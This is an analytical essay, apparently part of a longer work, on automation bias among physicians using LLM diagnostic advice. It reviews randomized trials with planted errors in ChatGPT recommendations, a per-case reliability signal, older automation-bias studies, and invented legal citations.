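*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations, which the researchers describe as error-free. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

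Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received. The plan registered before the trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave physicians points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each one, choosing a top diagnosis and proposing next steps. The table gives the preprint's results.

| | Error-free advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
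|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis alone | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each flawed case. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary for doctors. If those who didn't consult it lost nothing, those who did lost about 40 points on each flawed case.

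According to the trial's public registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and the researchers chose ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Lack of medical knowledge is therefore not an obvious explanation for missing them. These physicians were better placed to judge the AI's output than the tenant who could confirm that a court decision existed but could not judge what it meant.

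However, the 14-point difference doesn't measure over-reliance alone, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same three cases. A physician who noticed an error and worked unaided would not have been misled, but would still have missed the help the other group received. Such help can raise scores substantially. In an earlier trial by the same team, trained physicians scored 71% with an LLM and 43% without one.

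A third group with no AI advice would have separated the two effects. If physicians who saw flawed advice had scored lower than physicians who saw none, that would have shown that the errors misled them. The fall in the score for the top diagnosis makes it likely that some physicians adopted a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT, but the number is unknown. The scores also can't be converted into d' and c, which require counts of the right and wrong recommendations that physicians accepted.

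### Why the trial does not test the training

Every physician in the trial had taken the 20-hour AI literacy course, so the difference between the groups shows the effect of the advice and not of the training. The physicians lost 14 points when some of the advice was wrong, so the course did not make them immune. It may still have reduced the damage, since untrained physicians might have lost more, but the trial could not measure this without an untrained group.

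Answering that question requires many more participants and four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either error-free or flawed advice. The published interval implies a standard error of about 2.9 points for the loss among 44 trained physicians. Adding 44 untrained physicians would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a benefit from training only if the benefit were at least 11 or 12 points. Detecting a six-point benefit with the same probability would require about 320 physicians in all.

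The course could also have affected how often physicians consulted ChatGPT, since spending 20 hours learning to write prompts may make them more inclined to use an LLM. Training could then make physicians better at judging each recommendation while exposing them to more wrong ones, and a comparison of final scores would combine the two effects.

### Trained physicians with and without an LLM

The earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Qazi's team randomly assigned 60 LLM-trained physicians in Pakistan to use either an LLM with conventional resources or conventional resources alone, and 58 finished. Physicians with the LLM averaged 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2).

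Both groups spent roughly ten minutes on each case. Copying the LLM's answer should have been much faster, so most of the physicians probably did some work of their own.

Even so, the LLM working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Under-reliance may explain part of that gap, if physicians rejected correct output or never asked for it. Prompts may explain another part, since a physician who leaves out an important symptom gets a worse answer than a researcher who enters the whole case. Yet the physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, according to Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS). Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Copying every answer would have raised the physicians' average but lowered their scores on those cases.

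The large benefit from the LLM in the Pakistan trial is little evidence of the training's value, even though an earlier trial found almost no benefit. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the earlier trial, published in 2024, in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with an LLM and 74% without one. The researchers recruited those physicians by medical specialty, not by AI training. The physicians in Pakistan had far more room to improve, since the group without an LLM scored 43%. The trials also used different physicians, and at least some of the difference in benefit could come from the cases or the model.

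In both trials from Lahore, trained physicians missed some of the benefit of a good LLM, and their scores dropped when its advice was wrong. They may have had difficulty telling which recommendations to accept, which could explain both results. General caution could explain only the first, and general trust only the second.

### A warning signal for each case

If that is the difficulty, physicians may need information about the case in front of them more than further lessons about LLMs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received the same advice, with deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a reliability rating for each recommendation.

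The rating came from three LLMs. They were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to the registry entry by Lahore University of Management Sciences. Each model stated its confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour of a traffic light:

- Red meant that average confidence was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical datasets.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
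- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it amounts to about 15 points on each. However, the interval is wide, and a gain at its lower end would make little practical difference. The gain could also have come partly from correct recommendations, because a green or orange light may have led physicians to use advice they would otherwise have ignored.

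Both groups had already taken at least ten hours of training on LLMs, including practice in evaluating output, so the signals added something that the training had not. This suggests that information about a particular answer can help even people who already have general knowledge of AI. It doesn't show that such information is better than training, since everyone in the trial had been trained. Physicians without the course might have misread the signals or ignored them.

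The trial also can't separate the effects of the two parts of the signal, because the same physicians saw both. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect, because ChatGPT's accuracy on medical datasets is the same number for every case. That number can make a physician warier or more trusting, but it can't indicate which recommendation is wrong. The West Point cadets faced a similar limit when they considered how well tested their adviser was. The accuracy figure might even mislead physicians. If it had been 90%, a physician who believed it would have expected fewer than one error in six cases, when there were three.

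A signal that varies by case can do better. If a red light appeared for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones, the signal would have a d' of about 1.7. With half of the recommendations wrong, as in the trial, 80% of red lights would mark a real error, so a physician with 12 minutes per case would know which recommendations to check most closely.

Errors would presumably be less common in a clinic. If 5 of every 100 recommendations were wrong, the same signal would turn red for 4 of those 5, but also for 19 of the 95 correct ones. About five in six red lights would be false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore them.

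The errors in the trial may also have been easier for the three LLMs to detect than ordinary errors, because the researchers had inserted them deliberately. In normal use, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own. GPT-5.1 might rate its own mistake highly, and models trained on similar text may make the same one. A physician who has learned to rely on the light would then see green beside a wrong diagnosis. Testing the system on naturally occurring errors would show how often this happens.

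### Being told about errors and meeting them

A course can tell people that a system fails, or it can let them work with the system and see it fail. Experience might be more effective, since people who go a long time without seeing an error tend to stop checking. Researchers have studied both approaches with older kinds of automation.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone and varied their instructions. After training on automation bias and the errors it causes, people followed fewer wrong directives from the system (errors of commission) but did not miss fewer of the events it failed to report (errors of omission).

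One possible explanation is that a wrong directive gives people something to check and can remind them of what they learned. When the system gives no directive, nothing prompts them to check. The same may apply when a chatbot's summary of a contract omits a penalty clause.

Skitka and colleagues found that adding a second person did not help either. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation did not report and to follow its wrong directives. Two people watching the same display can easily make the same mistake, or each may assume the other is checking. The EU rule for biometric identification avoids some of these problems by requiring two people to verify a match separately.

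Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested the effect of experiencing automation failures. Twenty-four people supervised a simulated process with an automated system that raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. During training, some encountered faults that did not set off the alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

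The results were nearly the reverse of those for instruction:

| Study | Training | Errors of omission | Errors of commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Instruction about automation bias | No reduction | Reduced |
| Bahner and colleagues | Experience of missed alarms, compared with being told of possible failures | Reduced | No reduction |

People who had experienced missed alarms monitored the process more carefully for faults that the system might not report, but they did not become more careful about its diagnoses. They seem to have learned only that the alarm could fail, not that the whole system could.

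Someone who has seen a chatbot leave an important side effect out of a summary may start to look for omissions but still accept an invented dosage. A course that relies on experience with LLM errors would therefore have to include each kind that matters in the job, and it could easily miss one that appears only with the next model.

The finding about commission errors is less certain than the table suggests. If the 24 people were evenly divided, each group had only 12, and the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a smaller but useful reduction. The two studies also used different tasks and compared their training with different alternatives, so we can't conclude from them that instruction works better against one kind of error and experience works better against the other.

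Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It found automation bias in both novices and experts and stated that the bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The drop in commission errors after instruction is consistent with this, because training can reduce errors without preventing them all. An employer may well find a partial reduction worthwhile, provided nobody treats trained staff as a complete safeguard.

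### Debugging an AI system as training

Seeing AI make errors may help more if people also learn to find and correct them. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested this with 234 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed at the hotel. The participants were not professionals, but their training was more like supervised practice than a warning or a short text would be.

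Participants first judged each review on their own, then saw an AI system's answer, with the ten words that had influenced it most highlighted in colour. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after it, and the AI was right on eight in each batch. As training, three groups debugged the system on eight other reviews by correcting highlights that seemed wrong and judging whether the AI's answer was right. After each review, they learned whether the AI's answer was right and which highlights they had missed. A comparison group worked through the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback.

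The table shows the averages for the 177 people who did the debugging.

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Participants took less of the AI's advice after debugging, and their accuracy fell. They did not get better at resisting wrong advice, though this finding is uncertain because each batch contained only two wrong answers. Reliance fell most among people who debugged the AI's errors first and saw its successes later, with their switching rate dropping from 39% to 29%.

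These before-and-after figures can't show that debugging caused the decline. When He and colleagues compared all four groups, including the one that had not debugged anything, they found no significant differences in how reliance changed. The study took 51 minutes on average, so tiredness or loss of interest may explain some of the decline. Debugging produced no clear improvement in the experiment.

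The choice of task may have worked against the training. Participants were too sceptical from the start, believing the AI was right on about 5.8 of ten reviews when it was right on eight. Their final answers across both batches were 64% correct, but they would have scored 80% by copying all of the AI's answers. People who underestimate an AI need to accept more of its advice, and practice with its errors gives them further reasons to reject it.

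The AI was also wrong on four of the eight debugging reviews, compared with two in ten during the test. Such practice could teach people that the system is much less reliable than it is. Participants' estimates offer only weak support for this explanation, because they hardly changed after debugging. The largest drop, from 6.0 to 5.6 out of ten, was among people who saw the errors first.

The feedback probably did little to help people recognise the next error. A participant might learn that the AI had wrongly treated the word "Monaco" as a sign of a fake review, but that wouldn't show whether the AI was wrong about the next review, which may not mention Monaco. By contrast, a programmer who discovers that Copilot guesses column names when it has no access to the data can use that knowledge in many later tasks.

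Training with errors therefore seems to work only if the errors recur in a form that people can learn to recognise. A hospital could collect mistakes an LLM has made, group them by cause and let physicians practise on new examples of each. It would also have to mix in correct recommendations at a realistic rate and, if the exercises contain extra errors, tell physicians what the realistic rate is. Physicians who practised only on mistakes could start rejecting more correct answers, as the Estonian students did after their lesson.

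### Mistakes by informed people at work

Incidents outside the laboratory give little reason to expect that even extensive training will be enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and army and navy air defence systems. It says that automation bias can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users" to make crucial and even obvious errors. Airline pilots train for far longer than the physicians in Lahore did, so a lack of training hours alone is unlikely to explain the pilots' mistakes. The paper still recommends training, along with changes to system design and to how organisations use the systems.

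Invented citations are a simpler case than an aircraft accident, because a quick search will usually expose them. But the American lawyers who filed the brief with six invented citations may not have known that LLMs invent cases, so we can't conclude from the brief alone that AI literacy failed to protect them.

The same mistake would be more informative if it came from a lawyer whom a judge had already warned, or from an AI researcher submitting a conference paper, because neither could easily claim not to know about hallucinations. A single confirmed case would prove that knowing about them is not always enough to prevent the mistake. But an investigator would still need to find out who added the citation, since a paper may have ten authors, and the one who added it may know much less about LLMs than the others.

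Even a large number of such cases can't show how often informed people accept invented citations, because courts and conferences receive only the ones that authors failed to catch. Suppose that over a year, lawyers who know about hallucinations get 2,000 invented citations in their drafts and remove 1,900, while other lawyers, who use LLMs less, get 200 and remove 150. The informed lawyers would file 100 invented citations and the others 50. Based on court records alone, the informed lawyers would look twice as careless, although they accepted only 5% of the invented citations they saw and the others accepted 25%.
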